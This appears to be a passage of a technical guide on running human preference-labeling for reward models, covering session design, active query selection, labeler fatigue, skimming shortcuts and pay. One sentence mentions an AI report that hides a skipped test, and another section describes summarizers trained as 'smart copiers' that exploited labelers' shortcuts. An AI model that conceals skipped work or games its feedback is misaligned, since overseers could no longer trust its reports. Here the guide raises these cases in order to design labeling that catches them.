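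Using two readers per post is a reasonable compromise. The table shows six pairs of responses to the 570-word post, with no response appearing twice. Its figures are based on the assumption that answers about the same post have a correlation of 0.2 if they come from the same reader and 0.1 if they come from different readers.

| Readers per post | Pairs per reader | Total seconds | Effective answers per hour |
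|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 540 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 660 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 780 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,140 | 12.6 |

Adding a second reader takes 22% more time but reduces the effective number of answers per hour by only 4%. Two readers would provide 17% more effective answers per hour than one if all the correlation came from the reader, and 18% fewer if it all came from the post.

### Reading the summary before the post

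Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. This order suits summaries, which are meant for people who haven't read the original. Someone who reads flea summary A first will conclude that Comfortis is failing, then see the mistake when they read the post. But a labeler who starts with the post already knows that Comfortis works and may skim past the error.

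This order adds writing time but no extra reading of the post. If a labeler writes 15 words about each summary at 40 words per minute, a pair takes about 135 seconds instead of 90. The writing may not make labelers more attentive in general. When Sigurdsson and colleagues asked workers to describe each video in about 20 words, the descriptions added 36 seconds and didn't noticeably improve the workers' answers. Writing about each summary is mainly useful for catching summaries that are unclear or misleading on their own.

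A labeler who has read the post with the first pair of summaries already knows what it says when the second pair appears. A project that wants labelers to read summaries without knowing the post should therefore show each labeler all the summaries of that post before the post itself.

The labeler should read a user's question before the answer, because the answer may make no sense without it. Reading two reports before the long transcript they describe helps the labeler choose what to check, but it can also draw attention away from anything that both reports leave out.

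### A session plan

Suppose a project has 20 labelers and many posts of about 570 words, each with six responses. In each block, a labeler reads one post, ranks four of its responses and marks the lowest-ranked one that is still acceptable. A block takes five minutes, so a session of ten blocks takes 50 minutes. The project can shorten sessions if quality declines toward the end.

| Blocks | Material | Minutes |
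|---|---|---|
| 8 | New posts | 40 |
| 1 | A post that all 20 labelers rank | 5 |
| 1 | A post the same labeler ranked at least a week earlier | 5 |

Each labeler gets only one block per post, except for the repeated posts. Each new post goes to two labelers, who each rank four of its six responses. Two of the responses go to both labelers, so they both judge that pair.

The software shuffles the blocks, and the responses within each block, separately for each labeler. It keeps each block together so that the labeler doesn't have to reread the post. Newell and Ruths warn that random order can still put similar tasks next to each other, so the software should also keep posts on the same topic apart. A post that comes early in one labeler's session should come late in the other's, so that the same earlier posts don't influence both readings.

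**Repeated items.** The post that everyone ranks shows whether any labeler differs sharply from the rest. The post from an earlier session shows how consistent each labeler is. It comes from an earlier session because repeating a post on the same day would partly test memory. In the first week, when no post is old enough to repeat, labelers can use this block for practice.

The project retrains the reward model after each round, in which the 20 labelers complete one session each and together cover 80 new posts. For the first few rounds, it can update the model after every 20 posts instead.

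After five rounds, the project has 400 pairs that two people have judged, enough to measure an agreement rate of around 72% to within about 4 or 5 percentage points. If two readers agree on 65% of pairs but labelers match their own earlier answers on 85%, much of the disagreement comes from differences between readers, and a third reader per post may be worth the extra time. If both rates are around 70%, labelers are about as inconsistent with themselves as with each other, and the time is probably better spent on new posts.

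## Selecting the queries that repay the reading time

The session plan doesn't specify which posts the labelers should read. A project usually has many more posts than its labelers have time to read, and the AI system can write any number of responses to each. The simplest approach is to choose posts and responses at random. Active learning instead uses what the reward model has learned so far to find the queries whose answers should improve the model most.

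### Looking for confident disagreement

A single reward model gives one prediction per query, with no sign of how well the data supports it. Active learning therefore usually works with several models:

1. Train several reward models that all fit the answers collected so far, for example by giving each a different random sample of those answers.
2. Have every model predict how likely a labeler is to prefer response A in each candidate query.
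3. Score each query by how much its answer should help to show which models are right.
4. Send out the queries with the highest scores, retrain the models on the answers and repeat.

The standard score for step 3 is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. If p is a model's predicted probability that A wins, the uncertainty in that prediction is H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p), and

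score = H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that comes from labelers' inconsistency. The table shows the score for four queries and four models.

| Predicted chance that A wins | Total uncertainty (bits) | Labeler inconsistency (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
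| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Plain uncertainty, the first term alone, gives the last three queries the same score. The second query could be two flea summaries that differ only slightly in wording. All the models give each summary a 50% chance of being preferred, so the answer can't favor one model over another. The fourth could be summaries A and B, if two models have learned to reward smooth writing and two have learned to reward accuracy. Labelers should find that query easy, and their answer would count strongly against one pair of models.

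### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly a selection rule can do if it ignores the second term. In its example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second. A rule that tries to eliminate half the possibilities would ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, which look the same. Volume removal, a popular rule of this kind, gives its highest possible score to a query with two identical options.

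The researchers compared volume removal with mutual information in a user study. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and throwing, and 12 judged a real robot arm. In each task, they answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in mixed order. They rated the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior learned from those questions.

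Bıyık and colleagues counted questions rather than time. This probably doesn't weaken their claim much, because the recordings within each task were equally long and easier questions should, if anything, be quicker to answer. A bigger limitation is that their user study didn't test random selection. In simulations, selecting questions by mutual information led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, so the user study is better evidence against volume removal than against random selection.

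Responses can be hard to compare when they are entirely dissimilar, as well as when they are similar. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a mutual-information score that treats answers as unreliable in both cases. A model based only on score gaps would miss the difficulty of comparing dissimilar responses, since it predicts a confident answer when the gap is large.

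### Dividing by the reading time

The score so far does not account for a long document taking more time to read than a one-line question. The project can predict each query's time from its length, using the regression from the pilot, and then rank queries by information rate. Suppose one query is expected to yield 0.6 bits in 300 seconds and another 0.3 bits in 60 seconds. The first yields 7.2 bits per hour and the second 18. Five queries like the second would take 300 seconds and yield up to 1.5 bits. Even if half of that information overlapped, they would yield 0.75 bits, more than the first query yields in the same time.

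Most research does not weigh a query's value against the time it takes, according to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022), even though active learning tends to pick difficult and ambiguous items that may take more effort. A method that needs 30% fewer queries saves no time if each query takes 43% longer. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) reports that labeling times are fairly easy to learn and describes several methods that estimate them from document length.

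Recent preference methods still mostly count queries. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) looks for pairs whose winner is uncertain and stops after a set number of queries. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare patient outcomes and uses the number of comparisons as a proxy for the clinicians' available time.

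The exception is the word study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, but its time formulas don't include context length. Choosing informative words did help within each format. With simulated answers, reaching 75% accuracy took about 700 choices from random lists of four words, or about 500 from selected lists. It took 315 rankings of random lists, or 196 of selected lists. Within each format, the predicted time per list is the same for random and selected lists, so selection also reduces the predicted total time by roughly 30 to 40%.

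Two older approaches come closer to accounting for reading. In *Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker* (2023), people read search results in order until they found a relevant one, and the budget covered every passage they read plus the computing. The active learning methods did no better than random selection. *Anytime Active Learning* asks for a label before the person has finished reading, for example after 25 words, though they may not be able to answer yet. That would cut the reading to about 5 seconds at the pilot's reading speed, but nobody could judge the flea summaries from the first 25 words of the post.

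### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop asking queries. They subtract each query's cost from its expected information and stop when the result is negative for every remaining query. A given query becomes less informative on average as answers accumulate, so none of the remaining queries would become worth asking later.

To apply the rule to reading time, a project has to put a price on information. Suppose a labeler earns $20 an hour and the project values a bit at $2. The 300-second query is worth $1.20 but costs $1.67, so the project should skip it. The 60-second query is worth $0.60 and costs $0.33. If the project has a fixed number of labeling hours, it should rank queries by information rate instead.

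In simulations with 100 users, the rule stopped close to the best point in all four tasks. The cost in these simulations was the difficulty of interpreting a question, which was lower when two options differed mainly in one respect. The results therefore don't show how well the rule works when the cost is reading time.

The rule also assumes that the time a query takes stays the same, but a second query about the same text takes much less time than the first because the text has already been read. Suppose a long document takes 230 seconds to read and a short post takes 30. Comparing two responses then takes another 70 seconds for the document and 30 for the post. The first pair yields 0.6 bits for the document and 0.15 for the post, and each later pair yields three quarters as much as the first.

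| Context | Bits per hour, one pair | Bits per hour, three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Long document | 7 | 12 |
| Short post | 9 | 11 |

The short post is the better choice if the labeler will judge one pair, but the long document is better if they will judge three. A project should therefore calculate the information rate for everything a labeler will do after one reading, not for each pair separately.

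### How long contexts disappear

Choosing queries by information rate can remove long contexts from the data almost completely. Comparing a pair of summaries yields at most 1 bit, and it takes 1,230 seconds for the twenty-minute transcript but 90 seconds for the flea post. The flea pair is therefore chosen first if it is expected to yield more than 0.07 bits. Labelers would see no transcripts until the project had nearly run out of useful short posts, however strongly the reward models disagreed about transcripts. Asking labelers to rank four summaries helps only a little. Such a ranking yields at most 4.58 bits, and one for the flea post would still be chosen before one for the transcript if it were expected to yield more than 0.53 bits.

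The resulting reward model would have to score long transcripts using what it learned from short posts. It might never learn to penalize a report that hides a skipped test, because short posts contain nothing similar.

The simplest remedy is to give each length its own share of the hours and rank queries only within that length. The shares should depend on how often the AI system will meet each kind of context and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a project with 100 hours could divide them like this:

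| Context | Seconds per pair | Hours | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flea post and others of its length | 90 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 570-word posts with 100-word responses | 190 | 30 | 568 |
| Twenty-minute transcripts | 1,230 | 30 | 88 |

Another remedy is to score queries by what they should reveal about the contexts the system will handle. The clinical method in *Targeted Active Learning* does something similar, scoring a comparison by what it should reveal about treatment effects across the whole target population. Under this scoring, a preference project would give short posts no credit for information that is useless for transcripts, but it would still have to decide how to account for reading time.

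A project can also choose contexts at random and select only the responses. It might generate eight summaries of each post and show the labeler the pair with the highest score. The post takes the same time to read whichever pair the labeler sees, so this method can't bias the selection against long contexts. It makes the most sense for the longest contexts, where a pair of near-duplicates would waste twenty minutes of reading.

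Some queries should be random. If all the reward models wrongly prefer flea summary A because it reads smoothly, the score is zero because they agree, and the query that would correct them isn't selected. The lecture slides *active learning* give an example of a classifier that always queries the points it is least sure of. Its error rate settles at 5% even with unlimited labels, although 2.5% is possible. Reserving about a fifth of the hours allotted to each length for random queries would expose such mistakes, and some of the answers could serve as test data.

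### Tests against random selection

Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of choosing queries by disagreement in 2017. They trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. For comparison, they ran the system with random pairs, using 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random.

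The budget was set in answers, but the clips were all about equally long, so setting it in time would hardly change the result. Labeler mistakes can't explain the result either, because a program gave the answers. The researchers call their measure of disagreement a crude approximation. With only three models, some pairs will show high disagreement by chance, and others may involve odd behavior that the agent would soon have stopped.

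The first results for language models were more encouraging. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) trained two small models, one to complete movie reviews and one to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization with GPT-4 as the judge. The most successful methods chose pairs of outputs for which the model predicted a large quality gap, to look for confident mistakes. One of these methods first chose the prompts for which the model's output was most unpredictable. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's text to the original model's (for reviews) or to a human's (for summaries).

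| Task | Labels | Random | Large predicted gap | Unpredictable prompts, then large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Movie reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Movie reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

For movie reviews, 512 labels chosen by the combined method did slightly better than 768 random ones. But Muldrew and colleagues counted labels rather than reading time, and if each chosen pair took 50% longer to read than a random one, the two sets would take equally long. The chosen pairs might well take longer, because the measure of unpredictability adds up over all the words in a response and so tends to be higher for long ones.

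A later paper, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested a version of the combined method on four stronger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. With the same number of labels, the method did not consistently improve on random selection in how often judges preferred the trained model's responses, and it took about 20 times as long to run.

The method did prevent some training failures. With one judge, some training runs collapsed under random selection, which lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. Active selection left it unchanged. The benefit was much smaller for the other models. All the labels came from AI judges, so the extra computing was a large part of the total cost. The extra computing would matter much less if each label took a person twenty minutes, but the study gives little reason to expect better results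 from the same number of labels.

A query's value also depends on how the project will use the answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt and compared ways to choose two of the responses for an AI judge. It used the resulting data both to fine-tune a model directly and to train a reward model. The figures are improvements in benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

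| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted gap, with some randomness (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that seems plausible (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's response against a small one's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The second method is the closest to mutual information. It was worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and its advantage for reward models was just under the 0.02 that the researchers consider significant. Pairs with a large gap did much better for fine-tuning, even though their answers are often predictable, which would give them a low mutual-information score. Fine-tuning seems to benefit from a clear contrast between good and bad responses, whether or not the judge's answer is surprising.

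Melikidze and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their large gaps beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. They counted pairs rather than reading time, but most of the saving should carry over to time. Every method used the same prompts, with one pair for each, so labelers would have had the same contexts to read. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset, and random selection worked well for them, which the researchers attribute to its diversity.

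### Swiss tournaments

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament from chess, which pairs players with similar results in each round. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome. They tested it in a simulation of 100 items with hidden true scores and measured how well the estimated scores correlated with the true ones.

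With a budget of about 550 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain beat random pairs analyzed with Bradley-Terry. It also beat methods that compared all 4,950 possible pairs, which reached a correlation of about 0.96. In a second experiment with larger budgets, Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons on average before it ran out of informative pairs. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better, and the best method that compared every pair needed more than 15,000. The number of comparisons Swiss InfoGain used differs greatly between the two experiments, so its advantage with very small budgets is uncertain.

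Despite its name, Swiss InfoGain scores pairs by plain uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is highest when the predicted chance of winning is 50%. This works in the simulation partly because every item starts with the same rating, so a 50% prediction at first reflects missing information rather than a real tie. Later, the method selects increasingly close pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos measured only the number of comparisons, so a close comparison counted the same as an easy one, and the items had no context to read.

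Their simulation resembles a project with 100 responses to one prompt, where a labeler could read the context once and then make many comparisons. Most projects have a few responses to each of many prompts, so pairing items freely would mean comparing responses to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) found that including such comparisons made active learning significantly more efficient per label. But with 570-word posts, reading a second context makes each comparison 63% longer, so a comparison across prompts has to yield 63% more information to be worthwhile.

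### When random selection is good enough

Random selection is good enough for the first batch, because the reward models haven't yet been trained on enough data to identify useful queries. Muldrew and colleagues found no clear difference between selection methods after only 128 labels. Random selection is also the right choice for test data, which should represent the contexts the system will be given.

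A project can usually do without query selection when an AI judge provides cheap labels, since it can buy more labels instead of using computing time on selection. Selection is also usually unnecessary when contexts are similar in length and the responses already vary a lot. A project training a general reward model has less to gain from selection than one fine-tuning a model directly.

Selecting queries is more promising when people do the labeling, contexts are long and many responses are nearly identical. Even then, a project can start by choosing contexts at random within each length and discarding near-duplicate responses, neither of which requires several reward models.

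A project can test selection on its own material. It could spend 100 hours on random queries and 100 on selected ones, divide the hours between lengths in the same way, and train a reward model on each set. If the model trained on selected queries doesn't predict labelers' answers better on new, randomly chosen queries of every length, the project should keep choosing queries at random.

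## Fatigue, skimming and shortcuts

Choosing the right posts achieves little if labelers don't read them properly. Heavy reading lowers accuracy because people tire over a session, and because those who earn more by answering faster learn to judge without reading. Tired people mostly make scattered mistakes, which average out over many labels. But when many labelers rely on the same shortcut, they make the same mistakes, and the reward model learns them.

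### Labelers who preferred copied sentences

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to summarize Reddit posts and another to summarize news articles, each with 60,000 human labels. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, a result the researchers call worrisome. Copying the first three sentences of the text did even better against the human-written summaries.

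| Comparison, decided by a majority of three labelers | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model beats human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences beat human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Trained model beats first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The trained models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, though they usually skipped openings such as "hello".

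One explanation Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. On this account, labelers were following their instructions, which were to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the copying models, and judged 26 and 29 of them accurate. For models trained to imitate human summaries, the figures were 8 and 19.

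But that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The other explanation is that labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is very easy and quick. The researchers were collecting labels while the models trained, which made quality control harder, and they didn't notice the habit in time.

The agreement rates give some support to the idea that labelers shared a shortcut. On the Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time. When picking the most positive continuation of a story, a task where copying was no help, they agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other. The margins of error are up to five percentage points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

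Cutting the texts to 500 tokens may also have contributed. People had written the reference summaries from the full texts, so a true detail from the missing part would have looked invented. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because labelers favored copied sentences even more strongly for Reddit posts, which are usually shorter than news articles.

The paper doesn't say how the labeling company, Scale AI, paid its freelancers, but a fixed price per query would have rewarded the shortcut. At the pilot's speeds, reading a 375-word post and choosing among four summaries takes about 165 seconds. If checking four summaries for copied sentences takes 40 seconds, a price that pays a careful reader $20 an hour would pay someone who only checks for copying about $82 an hour.

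### Falling agreement among three students

Evidence that people get worse at labeling the longer they do it is harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 Setswana tweets in seven batches. The students' agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

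The students also became more likely to repeat the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end, although one student showed no consistent trend. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling without much thought.

The run lengths are weaker evidence than they seem. About 42% of the tweets were negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. If these tweets came in random order, a fully attentive student would produce runs averaging 1.6. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would raise the average to about 1.85 without any loss of attention.

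Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The time between labels grew in later batches as coursework and exams piled up. Tiredness, exam stress and drifting standards could all have contributed to the fall in agreement. The students may also have sat together and talked at first, although the software hid their labels from each other.

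Three people can show that such a decline is possible, but not how common it is or how large it usually is. One student's bad month affects two of the three pairs, and all three students had the same exam calendar.

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, studied preference queries directly, but with only five people in each group. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the group that chose the better response, 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and 0.03 in the group that set sliders for how much they supported and opposed each response. Du doesn't define quality for this measure. Even if the formats made no difference, the groups would fall in this order one time in six. The slider group was also the fastest, despite having more to fill in, but it may simply have had faster people. These rates aren't reliable enough for a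 designer to use in setting the length of a session.

### Thousands of people making repeated choices

Economists have much larger samples. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. Researchers can test for fatigue by adding a scale factor, α, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·[s(A) − s(B)]))

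A lower α makes answers noisier. When the scores differ by one point, people choose the better option 73% of the time if α is 1 and 62% of the time if α is 0.5.

Much of the worry about fatigue goes back to a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which α fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 choices. Daly later reexamined the question with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012). They analyzed five transport surveys with about 7,000 respondents, each of whom made 8 to 16 choices in random order. They found no clear downward trend in any survey, and in some of them answers became more consistent, as if people were learning.

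Respondents' earliest answers can be their least reliable. In a Danish survey that Hess and colleagues analyzed, people who weren't commuting favored the left-hand option so strongly in their first choice that travel time had no significant effect on what they chose.

A minority of respondents can also tire without it showing in the average. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) studied 624 people who each made 16 choices about protecting endangered fish in an Irish lake. It estimates that about two thirds answered consistently throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn early on and then tire toward the end.

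Other studies did find more noise in longer surveys. In *Does the number of choice sets matter?*, Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2011) gave 1,053 people 5, 9 or 17 choices about dental services. Answers were somewhat noisier with 17 choices than with 5, but people managed without problems. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, noise increased toward the end of the experiment, and the researchers attribute this to fatigue.

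The number of options matters too. *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) found that the number of options and the number of choices both affected consistency. *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* (Chung, Boyer and Han, 2011) concluded that five options and six choices worked best in its survey. But *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context* (Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller, 2015) found that people were more likely to quit when they had five options or when they had more choices to make. These results don't give a single best number, even for short descriptions.

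Two of these studies, by Caussade and colleagues and by Meyerhoff and colleagues, found noisier answers but no systematic effects on how much people were willing to pay. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, says that noise and dropout may increase as surveys approach 20 or more choices, but that this doesn't necessarily bias the results. Collecting more labels can make up for noise but won't correct a bias such as a preference for copied sentences.

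All these surveys are much lighter work than reading documents. In *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, the median time was 72 to 120 seconds for the first choice and 10 to 16 seconds for the twelfth. Sixteen choices at that pace take about five minutes. The results are reassuring about repeated choosing, but they are little evidence about an hour of reading. Most of the speed-up came right after the first choice, so getting faster isn't evidence of fatigue.

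### Workers who continued for hours or months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed online workers who described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. The data covered nine million annotations over three to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy hardly changed between the start and end of their time on a task:

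| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Each task took only three or four minutes, and workers could stop whenever they liked, so many may have left before they became careless. Hata and colleagues also measured progress over each worker's whole time on the task, so their averages would not show whether accuracy dipped at the end of every sitting and recovered by the next.

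Breast screening is closer to a long labeling session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports on qualified experts who examined up to 200 women's mammograms in a row. Their performance didn't significantly decline, and they became faster and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. The only other study on the question also found fewer unnecessary recalls, but it found a small, statistically significant drop in the share of cancers detected.

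Both results could mean that readers gradually become less willing to call something suspicious. Labelers might likewise become less willing to call a statement false. A project should therefore track missed errors and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same while one rises and the other falls.

### Inconsistency without fatigue

People also change their answers when they aren't tired. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, so they already knew the context well. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

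| First judgment | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| One response slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| One response much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

People could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been ties rather than reversals. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. In Du's study, the group that made simple choices had a similar self-agreement of 0.73 after a week.

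If a labeler's answer matches their settled preference 80% of the time, two answers to the same query will match each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. About a third of answers will therefore change when a query is repeated, even if the labeler isn't tired. To detect fatigue, a project that repeats early queries at the end of a session needs to compare those repeats with others that labelers answered while fresh both times.

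Repeats are also a slow way to detect fatigue. Suppose tiredness lowers a person's accuracy from 80% to 70%. The chance that a repeat matches an earlier, fresh answer then falls only six points, from 68% to 62%, and detecting that drop takes about 500 repeats answered fresh and 500 answered tired. Queries whose right answer is already known show the full ten-point loss, so about 150 early and 150 late answers are enough.

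### Telling fatigue from harder posts

Suppose a project sorts its posts by length, so that labelers start each session with short, easy posts and finish with long, hard ones. They get 83% of known-answer queries right in the first half of a session and 73% in the second. The drop could come from fatigue, harder posts or both.

To find out, the project has half of the labelers do the hard posts first:

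| Posts | Accuracy in the first half | Accuracy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% | 80% |
| Hard | 76% | 73% |

Accuracy on posts of the same difficulty falls by three points from the first half of the session to the second. At the same stage of the session, accuracy is seven points lower on hard posts than on easier ones. Most of the original drop therefore came from the difficulty of the posts.

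With 1,000 answers in each of the four cells, the standard error of the three-point estimate is about 1.3 points, and it would be larger if some labelers tired much more than others. The estimate also combines fatigue with any benefit from practice. Starting with a few practice posts that don't count removes most of the early learning from the estimate.

If accuracy on hard posts had instead fallen from 76% to 68%, the loss would be eight points for hard posts and three for easy ones. The project should then put its longest posts at the start of each session.

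In the session plan for 570-word posts, the software shuffles the order separately for each labeler, so early and late posts are equally hard on average. But agreement between the two readers of a post can't be used to detect fatigue, because the plan puts the post early in one reader's session and late in the other's. The project should instead take the post that all 20 labelers rank and compare how often those who read it early in their session and those who read it late match the majority.

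Another option is to repeat the same questions within a session. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* repeated its first four choices in the same order at the end, so harder questions couldn't explain any change in consistency. This suits short descriptions, but a labeler who has just read a long post would remember it, and perhaps their answer too.

### Queries that catch skimmers

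Choice experiments often include a test question with an obvious answer. *Public preferences for preventative dental care* used a question where one option was better than the other in every respect. For text, a designer can pair a good response with a copy that has an added error.

The error should be noticeable only to a labeler who reads the context, such as a claim in a summary of the flea post that Comfortis has stopped working. Some errors should be near the end of a response, where labelers in PreferRead skipped the most words.

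Known-answer queries also have to be ones that a labeler taking the likely shortcut would get wrong. In the 2019 case, the copied summary was usually the accurate one, so a labeler who looked only for copying would have passed most tests of accuracy. A better test for the flea post would pair copied sentences about the failed treatments, which are accurate but miss the main point, with a paraphrase that includes the question about Comfortis.

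Labelers shouldn't be able to recognize the test queries, whose answers are already known. Scale AI drew its test queries from the original model's summaries, which became distinguishable from the real queries as training changed the model's style. A project should keep making new test queries from the current model's responses. It should also wait for the test results before using a batch of labels, because Ziegler and colleagues found that a poor labeler's answers could enter training before the checks caught them.

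Looking for people who always give the same answer catches only the most obvious cases. In *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension*, 78 of 2,320 people chose all A's or all B's, and removing them barely changed the results.

A more useful check is whether a simple feature predicts labelers' choices. A project can measure how often labelers pick the longer response, the one on the left or the one with more copied sentences, then compare this with how often experts who read everything do the same. In 2019, such a comparison could have revealed labelers' preference for copying before training reinforced it.

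The project should compare early and late choices, because people's priorities, as well as their consistency, can change during a session. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns, and their dislike of losing whole weekends grew as they went on. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from fatigue, clearer preferences or strategy.

Ziegler and colleagues also suggest asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary instead of comparing summaries. Two people may disagree about which problem matters most but still agree that both problems are real. Explaining a choice in a sentence takes time, so a project could ask for an explanation on a random tenth of queries.

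### Pay and minimum reading times

Paying labelers for predicted reading time rewards skimming. A labeler who receives $6.83 for a pair based on a twenty-minute transcript earns $205 an hour by finishing it in two minutes. Hourly pay removes this reward and is therefore most important for the longest contexts.

Hourly pay doesn't guarantee careful work, though. The three students who labeled tweets earned an hourly wage, and their agreement still fell. Payment per task doesn't always lead to carelessness either. The workers in the study by Hata and colleagues earned a fixed price per task and remained accurate. They had only an image to look at, so they had little reading to skip.

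Threatening to reject poor work may not make workers more careful. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to different acceptance standards. Workers didn't adjust the quality of their work to the standard, but weaker ones often left when it was high. Strict standards can therefore help a project keep good workers, but they are unlikely to improve the others.

A minimum reading time limits how much someone can gain by skimming. If the software in the Reddit example won't accept an answer within 80 seconds, a labeler who only checks for copying earns at most $41 an hour instead of $82. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which presenting questions more slowly helped prevent careless answers.

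The minimum time has to be low enough for fast readers. A 570-word post takes about 114 seconds at the pilot's average speed, so a minimum of 57 seconds would allow for people who read twice as fast. But someone could spend that time looking at their phone instead of reading. Even accurately measured speed may be a poor guide to quality. Abdulmumin and colleagues found no relationship between how fast the students labeled a tweet and whether they agreed on the label.

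### Breaks and limits on words

Breaks make long sessions more comfortable, but whether they improve accuracy is less clear. In *Take a break*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2023) studied 45 breast screeners who each read 40 sets of 3D mammograms, taking 106 minutes on average. The 21 who had a break reported a fatigue level of 33%, compared with 44% for the other 24. According to a fuller report, also called *Take a break*, accuracy didn't differ significantly, perhaps because the readers were experienced or the session was too short.

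The study of 200-mammogram sessions recommends letting experts choose when to rest. It also found fewer unnecessary recalls just after short breaks than after long ones. Labelers should be able to pause whenever they like, but the software can suggest breaks between posts rather than halfway through one.

A project should limit sessions by word count rather than query count. Ten pairs of flea summaries take 15 minutes, while ten pairs based on twenty-minute transcripts take almost three and a half hours. The table shows what a limit of 10,000 words would allow.

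| Query | Words per query | Queries per session | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of flea summaries | 336 | 29 | 44 |
| Ranking of four 100-word responses to a 570-word post | 970 | 10 | 48 |
| Pair based on a twenty-minute transcript | about 6,070 | 1 | 21 |

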